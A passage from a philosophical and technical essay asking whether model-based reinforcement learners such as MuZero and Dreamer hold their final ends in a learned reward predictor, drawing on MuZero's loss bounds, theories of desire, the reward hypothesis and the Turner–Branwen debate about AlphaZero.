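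Although the twin drops out of the class, planning with it still leads to going and then taking the coin, which is the best plan even when leaving is possible. The harm comes while the agent behaves poorly in room B. If its current policy there is to leave, going is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.5, but the twin values going at 0.9.

### How MuZero's loss constrains reward

An agent in training cannot check every policy, and the result that Grimm and colleagues proved about MuZero concerns only one, the policy that the agent is currently following. Using a slightly simplified loss with plain squared errors, they showed that

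C × (average MuZero loss) ≥ (proper value equivalence error)².

The error on the right measures how far the policy's true value in a state is from the model's K-step estimate, which is the sum of the rewards the model predicts over K steps and the true value of the state it reaches. The constant C is positive and does not depend on the model.

The proof splits that error into parts that MuZero's loss already penalises. One part is the error in the agent's value function, which the proof bounds by the mismatch between the function's output and n real steps of reward plus its output at the end of them. The other parts are the error in the value assigned to the latent state after K imagined steps and the error in predicted reward at each of those steps. The proof also assumes smoothness, meaning that the value function's worst error in any state is at most g times its average error over the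 states that the policy visits.

The bound is loose in practice. With MuZero's Atari settings (K = 5, n = 10 and γ = 0.997) and g at its minimum of 1, C is about 4,800. An average loss of zero guarantees correct values, but a loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the error is below 7. A model with zero MuZero loss is properly value-equivalent for the current policy, but a properly value-equivalent model can have a large MuZero loss.

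The twin is an example. When the agent goes to B and takes the coin in real play, the rewards are 0 and 1. The twin predicts 0.9 and then 0, because its episode ends after the first step, so the squared errors are 0.81 and 1. The value loss also rules out the twin, because the value of room B is 1 but the twin's episode has ended by then.

The reward loss is still needed because a model can have zero value loss and still predict the wrong reward. Suppose that "go" leads to room B, whose latent state has the correct value of 1, but the reward predictor wrongly outputs 0.9 for the move. The value loss is zero because MuZero predicts each value directly from a latent state, not from the predicted rewards. The search, however, adds the predicted reward to the discounted value and estimates the value of going as 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The reward loss corrects this error. It is also the only part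 of training that ties a reward to a particular step, since the transitions have no target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a world model as deliberately misspecified, correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

The reward loss applies only to steps the agent actually took, but the search also considers steps it didn't take. If the agent has always taken the coin in room B, the network can only generalise from other steps to predict the reward for leaving.

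MuZero has some protection against bad reward predictions for untested actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the search a list of legal moves only for the current position, not for the positions it simulates. They report that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training data. An action with a tiny policy prior gets few visits, so its untested reward prediction rarely affects the comparison. The low prior also makes the search neglect an untested action that would earn a high reward.

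The other limit is depth, because a search can follow a promising line beyond the five steps that training covers, where the model's predictions have never been corrected. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero more simulations per move, its Atari scores rose until about 100 simulations and then fell slightly. In Go, the model still performed well in searches about a hundred times longer than those it had trained on. The researchers suggest that the Atari model is less accurate. The Atari search also uses predicted rewards, unlike the Go search, but the experiment does not separate errors in reward from errors in the transitions or values.

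One remedy is to require the model to predict correct values under more policies. Grimm and colleagues periodically stored MuZero's policy and value networks during training and added a loss that made the model also predict the values of up to 128 past policies. Over 57 Atari games, the version with the extra loss had a modestly higher median score (p = 0.044 in a paired test across the games). Past policies took different paths from the same states, and a difference of this kind exposed the twin once the agent could leave room B. He and colleagues measured how closely a trained MuZero comes to value equivalence.

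### Chance and the half coin

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so a given latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state. Several later agents use models that sample from multiple possible outcomes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that with such models, MuZero's loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the right one.

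If the caretaker puts the coin in room B only half the time, the room is worth 1 on some days and 0 on others. A correct model samples each case half the time. The loss compares one sampled outcome with one real outcome, and these disagree half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. A model in which room B always contains half a coin has a squared error of 0.25 every time, so its loss is lower than the correct model's.

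In general, the loss equals the error in average value plus the variance of the values that the model samples, so training can lower the loss by making the model's predicted futures less varied than real ones. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by drawing at least two samples, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. They also recommend training the value function with an ordinary one-step method, because the corrected loss still ensures only that values are right on average.

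The problem does not arise for a deterministic model. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model is enough for correct one-step values even in a random environment, because it can predict an imaginary average state that has the right value.

### Internal rewards with no target

Two designs older than MuZero plan with a quantity called a reward, but neither trains that quantity to match the environment's reward.

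Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, built a network that estimates values by running an abstract model forward. At each internal step the model outputs a new internal state, an internal reward, an internal discount and a value. The network combines them into a total:

g = r¹ + γ¹(r² + γ²(… + γᵏvᵏ))

Training moves the total that the predictron computes from its rewards r, discounts γ and values v towards the return in the real environment. No individual r, γ or v has its own target. The predictron also has no actions, and it estimates the return under a fixed policy.

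For room A, under the policy of going and taking the coin, a one-step predictron needs r¹ + γ¹v¹ = 0.9. It can reach that with a reward of 0, a discount of 0.9 and a value of 1, which matches the real building. It can also use a reward of 0.9 and a discount of 0, which matches the twin, or a reward of 5, a discount of 1 and a value of −4.1, which matches neither. Silver and colleagues accept this freedom, noting that one internal step may have a higher reward than any the environment can give, or may jump to the end of a corridor.

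The predictron's internal structure did help. In random mazes and a simulated game of pool, the predictron made much smaller errors when it learned its internal rewards and discounts than when the rewards were fixed at 0 and the discounts at 1. Used to choose among 256 opening shots, it pocketed 27 coloured balls in 50 games, while an ordinary network of the same depth pocketed 10. When the task was to predict a path through a maze, the successive partial totals filled in the path from its start, often several cells at a time, although the network was trained only on complete paths. So internal steps can come to follow the order of events, but nothing fixes how much of the real future one step covers.

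Divergence, the gap between a predicted reward and what the reward function would give for the same step, has no clear meaning here, because an internal step that jumps down a corridor doesn't correspond to any real step. The total is a prediction that can be checked against the return, but each internal reward is only a term in that total, and an error in one can cancel an error in another.

*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) tested an intermediate approach, in which the model's rewards are still trained on real rewards but are also adjusted to fit the agent's values. The agents alternated ordinary learning from real steps with an extra update that made their model and value function agree in imagined rollouts. In one version, this update adjusted the model's rewards and transitions to fit the current values. In small random environments, that made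 the agent worse at estimating the value of a fixed policy than an agent without the extra update. A version whose extra update changed the values and transitions but not the rewards learned faster than the usual method. When the agents also had to choose their actions, the differences were smaller and the first version was competitive. Farquhar and colleagues note that agreement alone is easy to achieve, because a model that predicts no reward anywhere agrees perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere.

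*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) departs further from the environment's reward. Its network receives a map of a grid with obstacles and a goal. One part turns the map into a "reward image", which assigns a number to each cell. A planning module then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to that image, and a final part turns the resulting values near the agent's position into an action. In the main grid experiments, the researchers trained the whole network to imitate shortest paths, using data that contained positions and correct moves but no rewards.

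The network learned a reward image that was strongly positive at the goal, strongly negative at obstacles and slightly negative everywhere else. On unseen maps of 28 by 28 cells, it reached the goal in 97% of trials, against 74.2% for a standard convolutional network. Tamar and colleagues also trained the network by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. It again beat the standard network on unseen maps, by 82.5% to 33.1% on the larger grid. Even then, they used the received reward to train the choice of moves and did not compare it directly with the reward image.

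The reward image looks like a sensible reward function, but part of it compensates for a defect in the transitions. The planning module uses the same movement rule in every cell, so it cannot represent an obstacle that blocks the way. The network avoids obstacles only because its reward image penalises them. It also differs from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour but, as Tamar and colleagues note, needs to know the transitions. When a network learns both, a transition rule that blocks a cell and a reward that heavily penalises entering it can lead to the same moves.

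Training tests only the final action, so the reward image does not predict the environment's reward and has to be right only as far as the actions depend on it. Yet the planning module compares routes by the values in this image, so by the comparison test they are its standard. If read as ends, these values include an aversion to obstacles, and a large enough reward behind a wall would make the planner rank a route through the wall highest.

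## Whether the predictor is a desire or a belief about reward

A planner's numbers can look like ends without being ends. The value iteration network penalised walls only because it had no other way to represent that a wall blocks the path. To conclude that an agent's final ends lie in its reward predictor, we need an argument, and it rests on three premises:

1. The agent compares imagined futures by the reward it predicts for them.
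2. The standard by which an agent compares futures for their own sake fixes its final ends.
3. The agent holds no further standard from which it derives the predicted rewards.

A chess program that counts pieces shows why the last premise is needed. It prefers positions where it is a queen ahead, but it will give up the queen if its search finds a checkmate. Winning is the further standard, and the piece count is only a proxy for it. While planning, Dreamer and MuZero have nothing like the checkmate that could override their predicted rewards. Training, though, repeatedly adjusts the predictor to match the reward signal. Much of the disagreement is about whether that signal is a standard the agent holds or an outside force that changes what the agent wants.

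### A desire-driven agent and its editor

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* ("RL" is reinforcement learning), treats the process that shapes an agent's desires as an outside force. The sketch begins with an agent that has no desires and a demon that can get inside its head and edit them. The demon sees the reward signal and the agent's own estimate of how well it is fulfilling its desires. If the agent gives a scenario 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon edits the desires to narrow the gap. It understands neither the world nor what the desires mean, so it follows crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about when the mismatch occurs.

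In Dreamer and MuZero, the desires correspond to the reward predictor and value function, and the demon to the training algorithm. The agent and demon together maximise reward, but the agent alone pursues whatever it has come to desire, which Byrnes argues is generally something other than maximising the reward signal.

Suppose a new agent in the two-room building stumbles on the coin and receives a reward of 1. The demon makes the coin more desirable, but it may also do this for a lamp beside the coin. If the coin and lamp always appear together, later rewards will not distinguish them. The agent then wants coins and lamps, which are things in its world model, and it need not have any concept of the reward signal.

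In Byrnes's account, the agent can find an imagined rollout on which its value function and reward predictor disagree and adjust one to fit the other, but only the demon can direct the agent's desires towards particular things in the world. Farquhar and colleagues noticed the same limit in their self-consistency update, which a model with no reward anywhere satisfies perfectly.

Byrnes uses "desire" for more than final ends. It covers anything that leads the agent to do one thing rather than another when both are open to it. The value of 0.9 for going to room B is therefore a desire, although the agent goes there only for the coin. The sketch thus counts both the predictor and the value function as desires, and it needs the premise about comparing futures for their own sake to single out the predictor. The sketch also does not prove that the demon edits desires, because when training moves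 the coin's predicted reward from 0 to 1, it could equally be correcting a mistaken belief.

### Why a planner has to learn its standard

The demon builds up the desires from experience. Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that in a complicated world designers can't simply write them in. The argument concerns an agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world according to how much the agent prefers it.

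Suppose the designers want a planner that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe. They could write a rule that scores what the agent sees, but they would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The agent would also lose points whenever it looked away, so it would watch paperclips instead of making more. They could instead score the agent's internal state, which can keep track of paperclips that are out of view. But they would need to know how that state encodes paperclips before the agent had learned the encoding, and the rule would break if further learning changed it.

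Millidge concludes that such a planner has to learn its utility function from examples, much as it learns everything else, but concedes that the argument is not a proof. Chess and Go are exceptions because their rules define both the board and what counts as winning. Dreamer fits the argument well because its encoder learns the code for the latent state during training, so nobody could have written a rule for scoring that code beforehand. Millidge finds some comfort in the conclusion because a learned utility function can misgeneralise but should generalise about as well as the agent's other knowledge, and designers can correct it with more examples.

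This gives good reason to expect planners in general to compare futures by a learned standard, but it leaves open whether that standard is a desire or a belief about reward. Each training example pairs a situation with a score, and a network that has learned which score goes with which situation may have only a belief about scores.

### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Butlin also argues that learners which search forward through a model of their environment are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes one such system, R-Max, which plans from learned tables of transitions and rewards, as the model-based agent in the two-room building did. R-Max would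 go to room B because its tables contain a reward of 1 for the coin and a route there.

Butlin holds that a system's goals depend on its history rather than on its reward table. A system has a goal only if learning has preserved some of its behaviour because that behaviour led to more reward over whole episodes. Its goal is then greater reward, whatever its tables currently contain. If R-Max's table wrongly listed 0.5 for a coin whose actual reward is 1, the agent would stay in room A and fall short of its own goal. This account is incompatible with the premise that the standard of comparison fixes the agent's ends.

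On this account, whether a system has goals depends on its history, so two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they have them. A network trained to copy every move of a reinforcement learner would not be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to what its actions led to. An agent keeps its goals after engineers switch off its learning, because the right kind of process still explains what it does.

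Dreamer 4 is an awkward case for this criterion, by which imitators have no goals. Its policy starts as an imitator and then learns from predicted rewards in imagination. If imagined episodes count as interaction with an environment, this learning history suggests that Dreamer 4's goal is the predictor's output, although the predictor itself learned from the researchers' event labels. Butlin also notes that the account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. It may therefore supply a standard for judging an agent's success without describing what guides the agent's behavior.

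### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder also ties ends to learning, but to learning in the present. The best-known theories of desire start from its familiar effects. On the action-based theory, for instance, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea. Schroeder instead looked for the brain mechanism that produces those effects and identified it as the dopamine-releasing reward system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

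Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the reward system as constantly computing both the reward the organism is receiving now and the reward it can expect next. The difference between the expected and received reward is the learning signal. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, his co-author on a later version of the theory, identify desires with states involved in computing the reward received. On their view, a dancer wants his partner's approval if her smile sets off a positive learning signal in his brain.

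Applied to a game-playing agent, Schroeder's theory locates the desire for the coin in whatever turns taking the coin into a reward signal. In an animal this mechanism is in the brain, but in Dreamer or MuZero it is the reward function, which usually runs in the game's code. So either the agent includes part of the game's code or it has no desires of its own. The theory also implies that an agent loses its desires when its engineers switch off learning, even if it keeps planning ahead and fetching the coin. Schroeder's critics already find it hard to accept that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, as the theory allows. It is at least as hard to accept that a planner that pursues the coin in every layout of the building desires nothing.

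An argument from Arpaly and Schroeder counts against treating Dreamer's reward predictor as a desire, even though the actor learns from the rewards it predicts for imagined steps. A prediction is true or false because it makes a claim about how the world will be, and a desire is neither.

Pober keeps the theory's framework but locates desires in the expectation of reward. One reason is cases like Homer's. Homer remembers loving a certain chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he then finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's version, he did not want that bar, only a taste he wrongly believed it had. Pober thinks Homer plainly wanted the bar.

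The main argument is that a desire has to be active before the action it motivates, but the part of the agent that receives reward responds only once the reward arrives. In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys earned apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived. After practice, the neurons responded when the light blinked, before the monkey pressed a lever. A planner has the same timing problem, because the reward signal for a step comes too late to influence the decision to take it.

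The monkeys' neurons tracked something closer to a value function than to a reward predictor, because the light, like entering room B, brings no reward in itself. For Pober, though, the desire is for the juice and not the light, so the theory still separates the end from its cue.

The two versions have different implications for addiction. In addicts, the system that predicts reward persistently overestimates how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the resulting extra pull as separate from the desire and argue that it reduces the addict's blame. Pober counts it as part of the desire, and on that view their argument fails. Similarly, if a planner's predictor outputs 2 for a coin that gives a reward of 1, the planner has either a desire of strength 1 plus an error or a desire of strength 2.

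The reviewer of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions a step that both versions need, from reinforcement to desire. Psychologists call something a reward if it reinforces behaviour, while in ordinary speech a reward is something a person wants. A theory of reinforcement becomes a theory of desire only if the two senses match.

### Reward as the only end

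On the belief reading, the agent has one final end, reward, and the predictor encodes its beliefs about where to find it. This fits the training well, since the predictor's loss depends only on how well it predicted the reward that arrived. The agent in room A goes to the coin because it wants reward and believes that the coin gives a reward of 1. On this reading, the agent does have a standard for judging its predicted rewards, which is reward itself.

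A drawback of this view is that the coin is no longer a final end. If reward is the only end, drinking coffee is just a means to it, as grinding the beans is. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, raises this objection against theories that identify reward in humans with innate signals from food, sex and bodily harm. On those theories, science and love would be worth pursuing only for the signals they bring.

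The objection is weaker if taking the coin is an instance of what the agent wants and not a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire for such an instance a realizer desire. For example, someone who wants to be civil may want to hold back a rude remark because holding it back is a way of being civil. Taking the coin is a realizer in this sense if the agent's end is to do what the reward function favours, but it is only a means if the agent's end is to receive the reward signal.

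The belief reading seems to draw support from the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They represent a goal as preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They proved that some assignment of rewards and discounts to individual steps reproduces the preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

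- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then mixing each with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves the A mixture better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
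- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee a utility u for whole histories, but the utility of a step could still depend on everything that came before it. The last one lets us divide u into rewards for single steps:

u(step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

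In room B, taking the coin is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. With "go" in front, the two histories are worth 0.9 and 0, so the gap is multiplied by the discount of 0.9, as the axiom requires.

Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between 0 and 1, and dislikes variation in its total. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is exactly 1. The second plan is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it. A reward for single steps can't reproduce this preference unless the state includes that memory. The goal of maximising one quantity while keeping another above a limit can also violate the axioms of independence and continuity.

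The preferences in the theorem cover every history, including those that the environment or the agent's policy never produces, so they determine the rewards up to a common scale. They would therefore have revealed the twin building, in which "go" itself gives a reward of 0.9.

Yet the theorem doesn't favour the belief reading, because it applies to whoever has the preferences. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent that holds the goal itself from one that receives rewards from a designer who holds the goal. Suppose that the coin pays 1 and the agent's predictor outputs 0.5. The designer's preferences yield a reward function that gives the coin 1. The agent ranks staying, at 0.5, above fetching the coin, at 0.45, and from its rankings we would recover a reward function that gives the coin 0.5. So an agent whose ends lie in its predictor also maximises a reward, the one its predictor outputs.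 We would need other evidence to show that an agent aims at the environment's reward.

### Agents that derive their rewards

Other designs do contain a further standard, which Dreamer and MuZero lack. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield observe that animals receive no score from their environment. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, so the animal has to work out its value itself. They propose that animals track their current state and a desired state, or setpoint, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between the two.

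Suppose an animal's setpoint is 10 units of water and its current level is 4. Drinking 2 units cuts the distance to the setpoint from 6 to 4, which gives a reward of 2. At a level of 9, the same drink takes the animal to 11 and leaves the distance at 1, so the reward is 0. At 10, the reward is −2. In a laboratory, where the monkey is always thirsty, its reward equals the volume of water, and a plain reward predictor would do just as well. But once the monkey had drunk enough, a predictor trained only on thirsty monkeys would still output 2 until it learned from new rewards, whereas a reward based on a setpoint would change at once. Real animals resemble the setpoint case, since their approach to food adjusts immediately to how full they are, whatever their earlier training.

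Byrnes describes a similar arrangement in which learned assessments feed into a simple, fixed rule. For example, one assessment might estimate how likely a plan is to lead to eating salt, and the rule would add points for salt if the body is short of it. The assessments are beliefs about consequences, and the rule sets how much each consequence matters, so the learned part alone does not encode such an agent's final ends.

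Neither design explains where ultimate standards come from. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire new setpoints, such as for financial stability or moral worth. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal is a kind of learning, which already requires an aim.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, while desires should make the world match them. Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a grocery list can have either direction. If it is a shopping list, the bag should be filled to match it. If it is an inventory of the bag, the list should be corrected when the two differ.

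We can test the reward predictor in both directions. Suppose it outputs 0.5 for the coin, and the agent takes the coin and receives a reward of 1. Training moves the output towards 1 while the coin's reward stays the same, so the predictor behaves like the inventory. Now suppose the output for the coin is 1 and the agent is in room A without a coin. The mismatch between the agent's situation and the one the predictor scores highly does not lower the score. Instead, the agent changes its situation by walking to room B, so the predictor behaves like the shopping list.

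The second result is less decisive than it looks, because someone who believes that the coin gives a reward of 1, and who separately wants reward, would also walk to room B. On the belief reading, this separate want is in the planner, which always selects the highest total. Defenders of the desire reading can answer that selecting the highest total is just how desires lead to action. A person who does what she most wants does not need an additional want to do whatever she most wants. The premise that nothing lies behind predicted reward depends on this answer. The planner's rule is the same whether the predictor favours coins or walls, so it contributes no particular end, which counts in favour of the desire reading.

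A second reply to the belief reading is that the training algorithm, not the agent, corrects the predictor. When the output moves from 0.5 to 1, the agent doesn't notice a mistake or weigh any evidence, and no imagined rollout includes the correction. This doesn't rule out the belief reading, because people don't correct their sense of distance by reasoning either, and it still represents how far away things are. The reply does show that the agent's own planning never treats a predicted reward as something that could be wrong.

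The test may also be wrong to assume that the predictor must be either a belief or a desire, but not both. Arpaly and Schroeder claim that predictions cannot be desires. Pober responds with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between a representation's content and how its owner uses it. I can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and I can also want it to be. The content is the same, and clouds would make it false in both cases. Clouds should make me revise the belief, but if I had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire should make me use it. By this criterion, the predictor is used like a belief in training and like a desire in planning.

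Millikan uses the term "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, for representations that both describe the world and direct action. A single number that records how much reward a step brings, and that the planner uses to rank that step, is a good candidate. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin proposes two comparable conditions for any state that evaluates something: it must track how good the thing is and motivate a fitting response. Butlin's example is the value network of AlphaGo, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The network affects which moves the program makes during play, without any further learning or reward.

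Calling a reward predictor a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes and directs, may explain less than it seems to. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's wider theory, which derives a representation's content from its function, would make every representation a pushmi-pullyu. Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition for the directive half, on which a state directs a system towards an outcome only if it makes a specific contribution to bringing that outcome about, and we can separate this contribution from any particular behaviour.

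MuZero's reward predictor seems to meet this condition when MuZero plays Atari games. If the coin moves to another room, the predicted reward for taking it stays the same while the search finds a different route. The Q-learning agent's value for "go" does not meet the condition, because it applies to only one action in one place. Dreamer's reward predictor can guide its actor to new routes only while training continues.

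A few philosophers hold that desires are a special kind of belief. Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends the view that to want something is to believe there is reason to pursue it, and argues that this is consistent with direction of fit. The view does not apply easily to a reward predictor, which is trained to be accurate about how much reward a step brings. The desire and belief readings of the predictor differ on whether that gives the agent a reason.

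### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx accepts that the representations inside the agent are estimates but denies that they estimate reward. On this view, standard reinforcement learning mistakenly treats reward as both the signal that teaches the agent and the quantity the agent should maximise. In animals the teaching signal has to be simple and innate, so it poorly describes what a person ultimately tries to achieve. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism instead treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which is what the agent aims at.

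A reward signal updates an estimate that is about something other than the signal. Perception works in a similar way. Light from an object produces a signal on the retina, and the brain uses it to estimate how far away the object is, so the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ (theta) determines the basic value of every step. The agent never observes θ, but it does observe reward signals whose probabilities depend on θ. It assigns a probability to each possible θ, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return in basic value.

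Suppose the coin is worth either 1 or 0, the agent considers both equally likely, and the signal is right 90% of the time. After one signal of 1, the probability that the coin is worth 1 is 0.9. After a second, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. With enough signals, the estimate approaches the true worth of 1. A predictor like Dreamer's, trained on the same signals, settles at their average, 0.9. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary learning methods also reach the right values if the signal equals basic value on average, but here it does not. These methods fail if the signal is systematically misleading, for example when basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar.

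An evidentialist agent that knows a certain meter always reads 1 learns nothing from a reading of 1, so its estimate doesn't change. Dreamer and MuZero have no model of how a signal might go wrong, so their training takes every signal as correct. Evidentialism therefore describes an agent that somebody could build, or perhaps people, better than it describes Dreamer and MuZero.

It is also unclear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx describes it as whatever quantity plays the role in the mind of regulating motivation in proportion to its size, and gives the example of Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy, but then it is hard to see what a reward signal is evidence of, or what would make his estimates wrong. We could also attribute almost any hidden quantity to an agent that lacks an explicit θ, such as MuZero, without predicting anything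 new about its behaviour.

### Telling the views apart

An agent that treats its predicted reward as a guess about something else should sometimes give up some reward to check it. Suppose the coin in room B either always gives a reward of 1 or never gives any, with equal probability. A well-trained predictor that has seen many such buildings but cannot tell them apart outputs 0.5. As with the caretaker's coin, going is then worth 0.45, just below the 0.5 for staying.

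An agent whose ends lie in the predictor stays in every episode, and by its own standard it does nothing wrong. An agent that aims at the reward itself goes once to find out whether it can get more. The trip lowers its reward in that episode by 0.05 on average. Half the time, it discovers that it can get 0.9 instead of 0.5 in every later episode, so the trip raises its average reward in each of those episodes by 0.2. The trip is therefore worthwhile if the agent expects even one more episode in the same building.

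An agent's willingness to give something up to check does not show whether it wants the signal itself or something the signal indicates. To find out, we need a signal that the agent knows is faulty, such as the meter that always reads 1.

| View | Premise it rejects | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Final ends lie in the predictor (Byrnes comes closest) | None | The agent never pays to check a doubtful prediction |
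| The signal is the only end | That nothing lies behind predicted reward | The agent pays to check, and it pursues a signal that it knows to be faulty |
| Evidentialism (de Font-Reaulx) | That nothing lies behind predicted reward | The agent pays to check, and it ignores a signal that it knows to be faulty |
| Goals come from the history of learning (Butlin) | That the standard of comparison fixes the ends | Nothing in present behaviour, only the record of training |
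| Desire is what drives learning (Schroeder) | That the standard of comparison fixes the ends | Nothing in present behaviour, only whether reward still drives learning |

By this test, Dreamer and MuZero fall in the first row. Their planners use a single expected reward for each step, and their imagined rollouts never include an update to the predictor, so finding out whether a prediction is right never adds to a rollout's score. Dreamer's bonus for varied actions sometimes sends it to room B, but no more often when there is something to learn there.

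The test can mislead if the world model already represents the uncertainty. Suppose engineers train an agent in many buildings of both kinds, let it visit room B several times per episode, and show it the result of each visit. Its latent state can then record which kind of building it is in, and its rollouts can include learning this from a visit. Such an agent would make the first trip even if its predictor encoded all of its ends, because the predicted rewards of later visits would justify it.

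## How much of the behaviour passes through the reward predictor

The argument that an agent's final ends lie in its reward predictor starts from the factual premise that the agent compares imagined futures by their predicted reward. This is only partly true of Dreamer and MuZero, because the value function scores everything beyond the last imagined step and, in MuZero, the policy prior influences which futures the search considers. The reward predictor could be a small part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

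### The predictor's share of a score

Suppose that an agent expects a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Its return is 1 / (1 − γ), or about 333 at γ = 0.997. A search that goes d steps deep adds up d predicted rewards and takes the rest from the value function. If both are accurate, the predicted rewards make up this share of the score:

share = 1 − γᵈ

| Search depth | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 |
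|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5 steps | 41% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 15 steps | 79% | 14% | 4.4% |
| 30 steps | 96% | 26% | 8.6% |

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports that MuZero's average tree depth in Pong is 15 steps with the usual 50 simulations and 30 steps with more than 400. At those depths and MuZero's γ of 0.997, the reward predictor supplies about 4% and 9% of the estimated return when reward is steady. MuZero would have to search 231 steps ahead for the predictor to supply half. In Dreamer's 15-step rollouts, the predictor's share is about 3%, because the λ-return mixes in the critic's estimate at every step.

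Predicted rewards can determine which plan the planner chooses even when they are a small share of the score, because it only compares scores. Suppose two plans reach the same state after 15 steps and one collects an extra coin worth 1 on the way. The coin is about 0.3% of a score of 333, but it is the whole difference between the plans. In Pong, the only rewards are 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. Often no point ends within the search, so the predicted rewards are all close to 0 and the choice depends on the value function.

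Predicted reward also enters the score through the value function, because past predictions helped to train it. In Atari games, MuZero trains the value of a state towards ten real rewards plus the search's estimate ten steps later. If that search goes 15 steps deep, its estimate consists of 15 predicted rewards plus the value function's output at the leaf, which was trained in the same way. A state's value therefore combines alternating stretches of ten real rewards and 15 predicted ones. For a steady reward, about 59% of the value then comes from predicted reward and the rest from real reward. DreamerV3 trains its critic mainly on imagined returns, and Dreamer 4 trains its value function only on them. So the predictor may directly account for only a few per cent of a score when the agent makes a decision, but for more than half once its part in training the value function is included.

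### Whether AlphaZero optimises reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disagree about what follows from this division of labour. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is existential risk), treats reward functions as tools for controlling how training updates an agent's parameters. On this view, training strengthens whatever earned reward in the past, and the trained agent need not aim at reward itself. Branwen objected in the comments that this fails for agents that plan with a model, and the two argued about AlphaZero.

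Branwen's main argument is that if AlphaZero expands its tree far enough, every line ends in a finished game with a real result, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the search's result. The network is then a cache, a store of results that saves the program from repeating a search, and adding a cache to a calculation does not change what it calculates. Branwen also points out that when such programs are ahead in Go or chess, they give up territory or pieces to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take large risks. They do this because the search passes back only wins and losses, not the margin.

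Turner would agree that an agent optimises reward if most of its optimisation came from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. Turner's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that ranks its actions by the reward it expects over possible futures. Turner denies that AlphaZero works like this, because it still played extremely well without search. Its strength would then lie mostly in a network that learned to evaluate positions, and that network could have come to favour anything that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. Branwen replies that capable agents will search for as long as searching improves their results, so the more computing power they have, the more often they will override the network's initial choice.

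The limit argument has to be changed to apply to MuZero. With enough search, AlphaZero approaches the real result because it has the real rules. MuZero would approach whatever its learned model ranks highest, so in Atari games more search would tie it more closely to its reward predictor, whether or not the predictor matches the reward function. MuZero's search also stops far short of the limit. It simulates a few dozen sequences of moves, while a game with only five possible moves at each step has about 30 billion different sequences of 15 moves.

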